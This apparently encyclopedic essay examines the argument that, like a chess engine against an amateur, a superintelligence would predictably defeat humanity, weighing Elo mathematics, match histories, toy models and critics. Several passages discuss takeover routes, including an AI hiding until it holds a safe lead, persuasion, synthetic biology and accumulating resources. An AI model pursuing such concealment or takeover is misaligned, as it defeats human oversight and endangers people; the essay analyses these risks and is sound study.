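# Chess and Go engines as a model for the outcome of a conflict between AI and humanity

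## The argument from chess engines and where it comes from

Proponents of the engine argument use programs that play chess and Go to predict how a conflict between humanity and a very capable AI would end. If you play Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, you cannot predict its moves, because if you could, you would play as well as it does. But you can predict that it will win. They argue that, similarly, nobody can say how a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would defeat humanity, but we can say that it would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the argument its best-known form.

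### Engines and the games they play

An engine is a program that plays a game such as chess or Go by taking in a position and returning a move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, a year after losing to him 4–2. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, 4–1. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov attributed Deep Blue's success to brute calculation, some 200 million possible moves every second. Today's chess engines play far better than Deep Blue did, on far less hardware. Stockfish is free and runs on a phone, so anyone can test the first half of the engine argument by playing against it.

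Chess and Go also share some features that most of life lacks:

- **Fixed rules.** Both players know before the game which moves are legal, and nothing they do during the game can change that.
- **Perfect information.** Every player sees the whole state of the game and every past move.
- **Zero-sum.** Whatever one side gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both.
- **A bounded set of moves.** In any position a player picks from a finite list. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and a full-sized Go board has 361 points.

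Both games also have an unambiguous result. Checkmate wins in chess, and the higher score wins in Go. Much of the dispute over the engine argument is about how many of these features a real conflict would share, and whether the prediction depends on them.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky worked out the reasoning in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, hosted on the site Read the Sequences, fifteen years before he presented it to a TED audience. In it, he says he believes that Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", but he is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. Since believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change his prediction of any single move, Yudkowsky asks what that belief amounts to.

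Yudkowsky expects the game to end in one of the positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on those positions. There are so many of them that the belief does not specify where the pieces will stand, but it is still testable, since a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it. Yudkowsky bases the forecast on knowing what Kasparov is trying to bring about "within the confines of the chess board" and trusting that he is strong enough to do it.

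Yudkowsky's second example, which has no opponent, is a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. At each junction he has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took a completely different route. Yudkowsky finds this odd because people normally predict by working forward from a known starting point, as an astronomer does when calculating the planets' future positions step by step from their current ones. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and no one needs to imagine the hundred turns to work that out. But the same shortcut also gives the coin's position at minute 37, whereas Yudkowsky can predict the car's destination without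 being able to predict any of its turns or even knowing where the drive began.

Predicting the arrival does require some knowledge of the driver. The driver must want the passenger to catch the flight and must plan well enough to get there. The driver must also know the city, which Yudkowsky treats as a relation between the driver and the place rather than a trait of the driver alone. A brilliant planner who had arrived in town that morning might well get lost. This last condition is easy to forget when the analogy is applied to a superintelligence acting in the world.

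The essay ends with what Yudkowsky then called "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", a kind of AI about which he hoped to gain this same abstract knowledge in an especially precise form. In 2008, the pattern was a reason to think that people might justifiably trust a mind whose individual actions they could not foresee, and the essay does not conclude that anyone is doomed.

### From a game to a conflict

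By April 2023 he was using it the other way. In a six-minute TED talk he compared a war between people and a smarter AI to a chess game between one of his listeners and Stockfish. He said he could not predict the course of the war in detail for the same reason he could not predict Stockfish's moves. If he knew where Stockfish would move, he could play that well himself. "But I can predict who wins the game," he said. He also forecast that the AI would devise its own strategies and technologies to kill people quickly and reliably, rather than send robot armies that humanity could fight.

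In the 2008 example, the reader watches a match between two grandmasters in which the favourite might easily draw, whereas in the TED version the audience member is playing and has no chance. The larger gap in skill makes the chess prediction much safer, but the comparison then depends on there being a gap of that size between a future AI and humanity.

After the talk, the host asked for one or two ways in which an AI might get the better of humanity. Yudkowsky first returned to the chess program, then gave the example of sending the design for an air conditioner to the eleventh century. Even people who managed to build it would be surprised when cold air came out, because the machine relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that they had never heard of. This example goes further than chess, where an amateur who loses to Stockfish knows every rule by which it won. Pressed for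 specifics, Yudkowsky mentioned extreme persuasiveness and synthetic biology, and warned that his sketches would get harder to follow the deeper he went.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the idea part of a general account of forecasting that separates "hard calls" from "easy calls". The introduction, as quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, gives two examples of easy calls. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, although nobody knows which numbers will come up, and an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, although nobody can track the molecules. In his review of the book, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, uses Stockfish alongside the ice cube as another example of an outcome one can foresee without knowing the path to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also use Stockfish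 on the book's companion site, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, where they claim that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it was steering toward.

The outcomes in the ice cube and Stockfish examples are predictable for different reasons. Ice melts because nearly every arrangement its molecules could fall into is a melted one, so nothing has to aim at that result. Chess has no such tendency towards a loss for the amateur, who might do well against someone moving at random. The loss becomes near certain only because Stockfish selects moves that lead to it. The ice cube shows that endpoints can be easier to predict than paths, but only the chess example bears on whether a particular agent will succeed in steering towards an outcome.

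### Vingean uncertainty

This state of knowledge is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human being with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue, so programmers who build a superhuman player give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as our becoming less confident about a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

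A reader of Yudkowsky's companion post on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that the second half of that definition does not follow from the first. Yudkowsky had written that when he faces a superior player, "the more the player's actual action surprises me, the more confident I become" of losing. The reader replied that an opponent who picks moves at random is just as unpredictable, and that each surprising move from such an opponent makes one more confident of winning.

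An Arbital thought experiment shows how uncertainty about a strong player's moves differs from uncertainty about a random player's. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option, giving each of 20 moves 5% if you have no idea. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its move at random from your probabilities. Your predictions for the two players are the same at every move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a fair chance against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, that suggests it has found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably the blunder it looks like. These expectations are consistent because you cannot calculate where every sequence of moves leads. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an explainer for general readers, likewise contrasts an opponent who chooses at random among reasonable-looking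 moves with Stockfish and the human champion Magnus Carlsen. You would be in real doubt about the result against the random opponent, but not against Carlsen.

Confidence about the outcome comes entirely from what one knows about the process that produces the moves, not from the moves being unpredictable. Anyone who says "we could not foresee what a superintelligence would do, so we would lose" has left out the knowledge of that process needed to support the conclusion.

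The idea also does not apply to very simple games. An ordinary adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no opponent, however intelligent, can surprise or beat them. Arbital therefore restricts Vingean unpredictability to domains that are not extremely simple and closed. Chess is complex enough, and the world is more complex than chess. This makes an AI's moves in the world even harder to foresee, but it does not settle whether the outcome is easier to foresee.

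### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the engine argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We know what the stronger side is trying to achieve.
2. We know that its ability in this contest is far greater than the weaker side's.
3. Ability decides contests of this kind.
4. Therefore we can predict the winner, even though we cannot predict the moves.

All three premises hold when an amateur plays Stockfish, and the evidence for them is ordinary. Programmers built Stockfish to win chess games. Thousands of recorded games, summarised in its Elo rating (a number estimated from past results), establish how strong it is. The result of a chess game depends almost entirely on skill. Yudkowsky illustrates this last point in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story from November 2025 in which a deluded club player proposes to team up with a visiting master so that each can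 cover the other's weaknesses. The master answers that the man could surely teach him a great deal, but nothing about chess. He says the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", and that within them one player can be "just better" than another. This is a good defence of the third premise for chess, but it also implies that being "just better" may be harder outside chess.

The premises need different support when the conflict is between humanity and a superintelligence. Proponents do not claim to know an AI's final goal, which many critics treat as a serious gap. They argue that its intermediate aims are easier to predict, because almost any goal would give it reason to acquire energy and materials and to prevent interference. The second premise has no record of past games behind it and rests largely on a definition. Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" for a mind much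 more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and "steering", by which they mean finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. If a conflict is a steering problem, anything that meets the definition will be better at it. But they limit the definition to problems where there is room to improve substantially on human performance. A definition cannot settle how much room a conflict with humanity leaves, which is what a sceptic about the third premise wants to know.

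Yudkowsky and Soares also make arguments about the real world that do not rely on the comparison with Stockfish. The sixth chapter of their book is titled "We'd Lose", and the companion page *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the questions the chapter addresses, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. If these arguments succeed, they provide most of the support for the second and third premises, and the chess comparison mainly explains why the arguments need not end in a single detailed plan.

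### A modest use and a strong use

People put the engine argument to two different uses, and it is much better suited to one than to the other.

The modest use of the argument answers people who doubt that an AI could win because nobody can say how it would. If Vinge's Principle is right, nobody could name the winning plan beforehand, almost certainly, even if humanity were going to lose, so the lack of a named plan is little evidence of safety. It is also little evidence that humanity would lose, because people would probably be unable to name a winning plan if none existed. Someone who put the probability of humanity losing at 10% before noticing that no one could name the plan should still put it at about 10% afterwards.

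However, the principle applies only to the stronger side's exact moves. A club player cannot say how Carlsen will beat him, but he can describe several ways a strong player might, such as winning a piece and trading down to an easy endgame. If people had searched hard for a way an AI could defeat humanity and found none that was even slightly plausible, that would be some evidence of safety. The TED host's request for one or two possibilities was therefore fair, and Yudkowsky was right to offer some.

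The strong use of the argument is to conclude D, that humanity would almost certainly lose. This requires all three premises to hold for the actual contest, not for chess. The two uses are easy to confuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, writes that a superintelligence could "very obviously" win a fight, and that nobody has to outline how, "any more than you need to know which chess moves will beat you". His point that nobody has to outline how is the modest use and is sound, but the remark about chess moves does not establish the "very obviously", which is the strong use.

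Even the strong use covers only part of the case for catastrophe. Adler divides the book's thesis into three claims: a superintelligence built with today's methods would have goals its makers did not intend, those goals would be best served without thriving humans, and it would be capable enough to get its way. The engine argument concerns only the third claim, because it is about who would win a conflict, not whether there will be one. Mowshowitz accepts most of the book's reasoning but inserts a "probably" before "dies" in its title. Adler is also less certain than the book, but he does not think the practical conclusion depends on sharing its certainty. He regards even a 1 or 2% chance that superintelligence kills everyone as an outlandish risk to tolerate if anyone can do something about it.

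## How a rating gap becomes a probability of winning

The second premise of the engine argument is that one side is far more able than the other. When an amateur plays Stockfish, their ratings measure that gap. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. A short formula uses two players' ratings to estimate how a long series of games between them should go.

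### Estimating and updating a rating

An Elo rating is calculated entirely from game results, so an ugly win counts as much as a brilliant one. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a newcomer's first rating is roughly the average rating of their opponents, adjusted up or down according to the percentage of points they scored.

After that, the rating moves with every game:

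new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. K sets how fast the rating moves, and FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Suppose a player with K = 20 has an expected score of 0.76. A win raises the player's rating by 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points, a draw lowers it by 5.2 and a loss lowers it by 15.2. A player whose rating is too high will keep scoring less than expected, and the rating will fall until the predictions fit the results. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1000 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction.

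### From rating difference to expected score

The expected score comes from the rating difference D, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a 200-point lead raises it to 0.76. With a 400-point lead, the stronger player should score ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. The formula does not separate wins from draws, so an expected score of 0.75 could mean winning three games in four and losing the other, or winning half and drawing the rest.

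The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* rates the best engine, Stockfish, at 3700 and gives the human record as 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak. The difference is 818, so 10^(−818/400) is about 0.009 and the engine's expected score is 1/1.009, or 0.991. Carlsen's expected score is 0.009, or nine points in a thousand games. According to the post, those points would almost certainly come from draws, because draws are so common in top-level chess. Carlsen would then draw 18 of the thousand games, or 1.8%, and win none.

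The second example is an ordinary player. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549. For a gap of 2449 points, 10^(2449/400) is about 1.3 million, so titotal gives their chance of winning as 1 in 1.3 million. This is also strictly an expected score, so two draws in 1.3 million games would match it.

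### Why the amateur's figure is an extrapolation

The figure of 1 in 1.3 million is an extrapolation, since no 1100-rated player has played Stockfish enough times to test it. It assumes that odds multiply. If A scores ten points for each of B's, and B scores ten for each of C's, then A should score a hundred for each of C's. A gap of 2449 points is just over six of these ten-to-one steps. If the true ratio at each step were eight to one, the amateur's figure would be about 1 in 340,000.

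The answer also depends on the curve used. Elo assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, whereas the formula above uses the logistic curve, which is easier to calculate. The two nearly coincide for well-matched players but diverge when the rating gap is large. For the 818-point gap, the normal curve gives Carlsen about 0.002 instead of 0.009. For the 2449-point gap, it gives the amateur less than 1 in 100 quadrillion. Results between humans fit the logistic curve better, but this evidence covers only gaps small enough for upsets to happen.

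Having Stockfish play the amateur would not help much either. FIDE calls the rating difference implied by a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and uses 800 by convention. If Stockfish won a thousand games in a row, that would show with 95% confidence only that the amateur's chance of winning a game is below about 0.3%. It would take about four million straight wins to support the 1 in 1.3 million figure directly.

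FIDE's table gives the favourite an expected score of 1.00 for any gap above 735 points, but when calculating most players' ratings, FIDE counts a gap of more than 400 as exactly 400. In October 2025 it lifted that cap for players rated 2650 and above. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a 2650 grandmaster facing a 1900 player, who now gains nothing by winning and loses five points for a draw. The change is a policy about how top players may earn rating points, and the 1.00 is not a measured certainty.

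When the rating gap is this large, things other than chess skill matter more. titotal thinks their real chance against Stockfish is about equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in its code, and that their chance against Carlsen (1 in 24,000 by the formula) depends mostly on whether he is drunk. If the computer crashed and forfeited one game in 10,000, the amateur would score over a hundred times what the formula predicts. Someone betting on a single game can ignore this, because the amateur is almost certain to lose by any of these figures.

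### Two pools that rarely meet

A more basic problem with the Carlsen example is that his rating comes from games against humans, and Stockfish's comes from games against other engines. In *Real engine ELO*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, De Billoëz (2026) asked how Stockfish 17.1 could be rated almost 3800 at blitz and 3600 at a slower time control on the lists of CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines. John Kominek, a hobbyist tester, replied that the two lists are unconnected pools and that the ratings within each one rank its members accurately. But anyone comparing an engine with Carlsen has to choose one rating, and his expected score is 0.016 against 3600 and 0.005 against 3800.

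Kominek also described an experiment that shows how misleading ratings can become when groups of players don't play each other. He let many versions of Stockfish play one another at small thinking budgets. At larger budgets, each version played only copies of itself with more or less time to think. Stockfish 10 and 11 reached ratings above 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600, even though Stockfish 15.1 would have easily beaten Stockfish 10 with equal budgets. The newer versions could always draw from some of the starting positions, which limited how far any opponent's rating could rise above theirs.

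Testers used to try to keep engine ratings in line with human ones. Kominek lists the corrections to the Swedish SSDF ratings, which the maintainers lowered repeatedly in the 1980s and by another 100 points in 2000, because the top engines looked too strong compared with humans. He doubts that engines will play new matches against people unless a sponsor puts up prize money.

Current conversions between rating scales are rough. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos mentions a rule of thumb that one CCRL point is worth about 0.7 FIDE points, with the scales meeting at 2800. If Stockfish's 3700 is a CCRL rating, it converts to 3430 FIDE points, and Carlsen's expected score rises from 0.009 to about 0.04. Ratings also differ between engine lists. According to the grandmaster Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, two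 lists roughly match near 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur strength. The Computer Chess Index (2026) runs bots on Lichess to link its own scale to a widely known one, but warns that the two are "not directly comparable".

Even Stockfish's current rating depends on the list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the back-rank pieces start in shuffled positions, and 3829 in Chess324, a different shuffled variant. These disagreements don't cast doubt on who would win, but they do mean that the third decimal place in 0.991 means little.

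### The record of matches

The most direct evidence comes from games that strong humans and engines played on equal terms. The last column below shows the rating gap implied by each result, calculated by applying the formula in reverse. A minus sign means the human did better.

| Year | Match | Engine's score | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 v David Levy | 1.5–4.5 | −191 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue v Garry Kasparov | 2–4 | −120 |
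| 1997 | Deep Blue v Garry Kasparov | 3.5–2.5 | +58 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior v Garry Kasparov | 3–3 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra v Michael Adams | 5.5–0.5 | +417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz v Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 | +120 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo v Lee Sedol (Go) | 4–1 | +241 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo v Ke Jie (Go) | 3–0 | indeterminate |

In 1968, Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years (Regan, 2017, *Chess and Informatics*). The first match settled the bet in his favor, although the program won a game against him.

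Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 was weak evidence of superiority, because the score was level before the sixth and last game. In 2003 Kasparov tied a match with Deep Junior. Chess writers usually cite Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz in Bilbao in November 2005 as the last human win over a top engine at a tournament time control with equal material. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, drew four games with Deep Fritz and lost two, one of them by overlooking a mate in one. He had received a copy of the program before the match to help him prepare.

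After that, elite players largely stopped playing top engines without a handicap, so the evidence that today's Stockfish would beat Carlsen is indirect. Engines drew level with champions and then passed them, and later engines have beaten those engines heavily. This is very good evidence, but the 0.991 does not come from games between Stockfish and Carlsen.

The change came faster in Go than in chess. Lee Sedol had two hours of main thinking time per game against AlphaGo and won only the fourth game. The following year Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, had three hours per game and lost all three games. Three wins are too few to determine the size of the rating gap, and humans later found ways to beat other superhuman Go programs by exploiting specific flaws.

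### What a first conflict would lack

The calculation needs many comparable games, a task that stays the same across games, and a rating scale that covers both sides. A first conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would meet none of these conditions. There would be no earlier conflicts of this kind to count, and no superintelligence has fought in the wars between human states. The task would vary with how much warning people had, which machines the AI could reach and what technology existed at the time. Nobody has a rating for humanity, let alone one on the same scale as a superintelligence's.

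Any percentage for such a conflict therefore has to come from argument and judgement. It could still be high, since people often make confident and correct predictions about things that have never happened before. A proponent can also reply that a large enough gap is obvious without a scale, just as people know without a rating list that a grandmaster will beat a small child.

Yudkowsky dramatises this reply in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, the club player, puts his chances against the visiting International Master at 40%. Tessa, a young woman in the town, looks up the title and tells him that a 40% chance would require a rating of about 2330. Humman objects that no single number can sum up a player, because everyone has strengths and weaknesses. Tessa answers that Elo ratings work because, if one player usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the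 first will usually beat the third, which doesn't require a number inside anyone's head. The stronger player will still find the better move in most positions, even if Humman finds it in a few.

Humman later uses the same objection against superintelligence. He says intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, so nothing can really be smarter than a human. Tessa asks whether he is any smarter than a squirrel. She also points out that the width of a woman's hips limits the size of the human brain, which runs on about twenty watts, so there is little reason to think human thinking is near the limit of what is possible.

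Tessa is right about this. The lack of a single scale does not show that two minds are close in ability, and an argument that would make humans and squirrels equals is flawed. But the story gives her strong evidence of the gap. The master has a title based on rated games, and he beats everyone in the club while answering instantly and editing an essay. When Tessa wants to know Humman's chances, she looks up a number. Humman judges the gap without any scale, and he thinks his game was close until he lost his last rook. Proponents can fairly take this as a warning that the weaker side may not notice how far behind it is, but it is also a reason to be wary of anyone's unaided impression of a gap, including their own.

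Tessa says that the pattern of who beats whom, which makes ratings work, "didn't have to be true in real life, but it is true". People discovered it by recording chess games. A commenter on the story, citing work by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, adds that real games often look like a spinning top. Higher skill generally beats lower skill, but at any one level some styles beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the circles shrink towards the very top. Another commenter replied that skill would still decide most games between two players picked at random. This supports Tessa's claim about games, but nobody has the results that would show whether conflicts between very different kinds of agent follow the same pattern.

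A third commenter imagined two chess programs that never make a theoretical mistake. The first picks whichever sound moves are most likely to trouble a human, and it beats people every time. The second offers a draw in every drawn position and, if the opponent refuses, steers towards positions where mistakes are unlikely. Assuming that chess is a draw with perfect play, nobody could beat the second program, yet its rating might never pass 1000. So even a perfect player's results depend on what it is trying to do and whom it is playing.

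The squirrel example has a similar limit. Tessa's question shows an enormous gap in intelligence, but plenty of people have failed to keep squirrels off a bird feeder. Humanity could no doubt do much worse to squirrels if it wanted to, judging by its long history with other animals. One reader of the story wondered how much more deluded Humman would have become if he had played a game with random elements and beaten the expert by luck. The expert would have been just as superior in that game, and Tessa would have been just as right to say so, but she would have had less reason to bet heavily on a single match.

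## Why the result can be predictable when the moves are not

Each player in a chess game makes about forty decisions, and the stronger player can win without making the better decision every time. Good and bad luck partly cancel over the game, while the difference in skill consistently favors the same player, so the result is easier to predict than the moves.

### How an engine chooses a move

Stockfish first lists the legal moves in the position, typically 30 to 40 in the middle of a game. For each one it lists the opponent's legal replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. With 35 moves available at every turn, there are about 1.5 million possible sequences after two moves by each side, and no computer could follow every sequence to the end of the game. Stockfish therefore stops at some depth and uses a small neural network to score how good each resulting position is for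 either side. Older engines used hand-written rules that counted material and adjusted for things like exposed kings and weak pawns.

The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine and that the engine will always choose its own best move. It plays the move that scores highest under these assumptions. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

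A chess engine can skip most of the positions it would otherwise have to search. Suppose Stockfish has found a move that keeps the game level and is now checking a second move. Once it finds a reply that wins Stockfish's queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without checking the other replies. In the best case, this lets the engine look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

AlphaGo and Leela Chess Zero search more selectively. A neural network, trained largely through self-play, identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the program spends most of its time on the lines that keep looking good.

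An observer trying to predict Stockfish's next move would have to reach the same answer as a search through millions of positions. Two moves often have almost equal scores, and another second of searching might reverse their order. Even running an identical copy of the program doesn't always give the same move, because small differences in timing can change the result when Stockfish runs on several processor cores at once.

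Not knowing which move an engine will play rarely matters for predicting the winner. If Stockfish is a rook ahead against an amateur and has five good moves, all five probably win, so it makes no difference which one it plays. The amateur may have only one or two moves that avoid a quick loss, and has to find them again and again.

### Small edges over many decisions

A toy model shows how advantages add up. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from real games or wars. Suppose each decision shifts the balance towards the stronger side by m on average, with a random spread (standard deviation) of s, and that the luck in one decision is independent of the luck in the others. After n decisions the stronger side's average lead is mn, but the spread around that average is only s√n, because much of the luck cancels. The probability that the stronger side is ahead is

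P = Φ(m√n / s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre.

If m/s is 0.1, the stronger side comes out ahead on a single decision 54% of the time, which an onlooker could easily mistake for no advantage. Its chance of being ahead overall is 58% after 4 decisions, 74% after 40 and 98% after 400.

Now give the weaker side a head start h:

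P = Φ((mn − h) / (s√n))

If the weaker side has a head start of 20s, the stronger side has less than a 1% chance of being ahead after 40 decisions but an 84% chance after 400. The head start is fixed, but the advantage from skill grows with each decision and equals the head start after 200.

Luck can also arrive in one large piece that no later luck is likely to cancel, such as an epidemic in one side's capital. If this shared shock has a spread of S, then

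P = Φ(mn / √(s²n + S²))

If S = 40s, the probability after 400 decisions falls from 98% to 81%. It would rise to 99.8% after 1,600 decisions, because the shock happens only once.

A mistaken belief that affects every decision does more lasting damage. Suppose the true edge per decision is m plus an error that stays the same throughout the contest and has a spread of 0.1s. The stronger side's chance is again 81% after 400 decisions, but it never rises above 84%, however long the contest lasts, because the error may be large enough to leave that side with no edge at all.

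| Decisions | Independent luck only | Head start of 20s | One shock, S = 40s | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | about 0% | 50% | 58% |
| 40 | 74% | 0.6% | 54% | 70% |
| 400 | 98% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 83% |

The 74% for 40 decisions is far below the certainty with which Stockfish beats an amateur. To get 99.9% from 40 decisions, m/s would have to be about 0.5, five times larger. Stockfish's advantage on each move is large, so the amateur's defeat is not evidence that a tiny advantage is enough in a contest of this length. The model also leaves out the way leads compound in chess, where a player who is a rook ahead finds the next gain easier. Compounding helps whoever gets ahead first, usually the stronger player but sometimes the luckier one.

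### How many decisions a conflict contains

The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that to win a conflict with humanity, an AI would only have to be slightly but consistently better at making decisions than any combination of humans opposing it. Its example is the team video game Dota 2, where ratings run from 0 to about 14,000. If every 1,500 points triple a player's odds of winning, a top-rated player in an otherwise average game is eight steps above the others and has odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1. The essay suggests that the real odds are even better, because expert players no longer make the mistakes that opponents could exploit.

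But eight steps is a very large gap. A player who is slightly better, by one step, wins three games in four. The figure of 6,561 is also an extrapolation, like the amateur's 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish. The essay's underlying idea is sounder than its example, because in the toy model a slight edge becomes a near-certain win over enough independent decisions.

An AI that spent years gathering money, allies and computing power would make many decisions, and it could make thousands in the time a human committee takes to make one. However, decisions count separately in the model only if chance affects each one independently. A thousand orders that carry out one plan succeed or fail with the plan. Speed also helps less when the next step has to wait for a factory to be built or an experiment to finish.

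A conflict can also end early. If m/s is 0.1 and the contest stops as soon as either side is 10s ahead, the stronger side wins just under 90% of the time. If a lead of 5s is enough, it wins about 75%. If people detect an AI and switch it off in its first week, it never makes the later decisions that would have given its skill time to matter. Humanity likewise couldn't make up for a decisive early defeat by being luckier later. Proponents can reply that a capable AI would foresee this and avoid an open fight until it had a safe lead. That would give it a longer contest, provided nobody noticed what it was doing.

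In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus objects that stories of AI conquest leave out what the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction: faulty information, breakdowns and people who don't do what the planner wants. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely in secret and depended on a chain of informants, spies and officers, each of whom told the next what he wanted to hear. Elkus thinks an AI that had to act through people would have the same problems, and he points out that Uber and Lyft drivers have already colluded to raise fares by tricking the software that manages them.

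Ordinary friction adds noise to each decision. If it doubled s, m/s would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the 98% after 400 decisions would become 84%. The stronger side would then need 1,600 decisions to get back to 98%. Putin had a worse problem, because his informants' errors were all in the same direction, like the repeated error in the last column of the table. A superintelligence should be better than Putin at noticing when its informants flatter it, but it would need some evidence that didn't come through them. Elkus says that his objections do not decisively refute the scenarios. He is right that many of the scenarios give all the friction to the humans, but it would be just as wrong to give it all to the AI.

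### Chaos and constant correction

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, thinks no amount of intelligence would be enough for an AI to win alone against every nation. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he supposes an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem humans work on. He imagines this contest as a game called Conquer the World and asks how the AI could win "if it can't even predict the weather for next week". In a chaotic system, small differences grow until forecasts fail, and Hoel thinks humanity as a whole is such a system. He also argues that many real problems have no shortcut for a smarter mind to find. He thinks that as strategy games get more complex, numbers and position matter more and intelligence often matters less. He says that even in chess, he would beat a superintelligence that had only a king and pawns.

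Chaos does make forecasts much harder to extend. Suppose an error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days out. Forecasters can therefore predict next week's weather, but Hoel could make the same argument using next month's.

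A reader of the essay replied that an intelligent agent can control a chaotic system without predicting it, and that you don't need next week's forecast if your plan works in any weather. Yudkowsky's friend drives to the airport this way, dealing with each red light or closed road as it comes up rather than foreseeing them all.

Regular correction can keep small errors from growing large. Suppose that at each step a small disturbance of size d pushes a system off course, and that any existing deviation doubles. After ten steps without correction, the system is 1,023d off course. If someone corrects it every five steps, it never gets further off than 31d, and if they correct it at every step, never further than d. Whoever makes the corrections only has to predict as far as the next one. Stockfish similarly searches again after every reply, so if the opponent does something unexpected, it plans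 from the new position.

An agent can correct a deviation only if it notices the deviation in time, has the means to counteract it and can survive its effects in the meantime. Correction is also harder against people than against weather, because people notice what the agent is doing and work against it.

Hoel's better argument is that the AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity. He compares it to a player of StarCraft, a computer strategy game, who starts with a single worker while the opponent's bases cover the map. Thinking a hundred times faster would not help much, he says, because the game itself would not run any faster. This argument would hold even if human affairs were perfectly orderly, but its strength depends on what the AI starts with. Another reader suggested that people might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer manage without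 them, in which case the AI would already control most of the resources.

Taken as an argument from chaos alone, Hoel's case would also wrongly rule out human conquerors. The reader who defended control pointed out that Genghis Khan and Alexander had been in a position to conquer the world, though neither could forecast the weather. But the reader also noted that both began with vast resources.

### Forecasting tournaments

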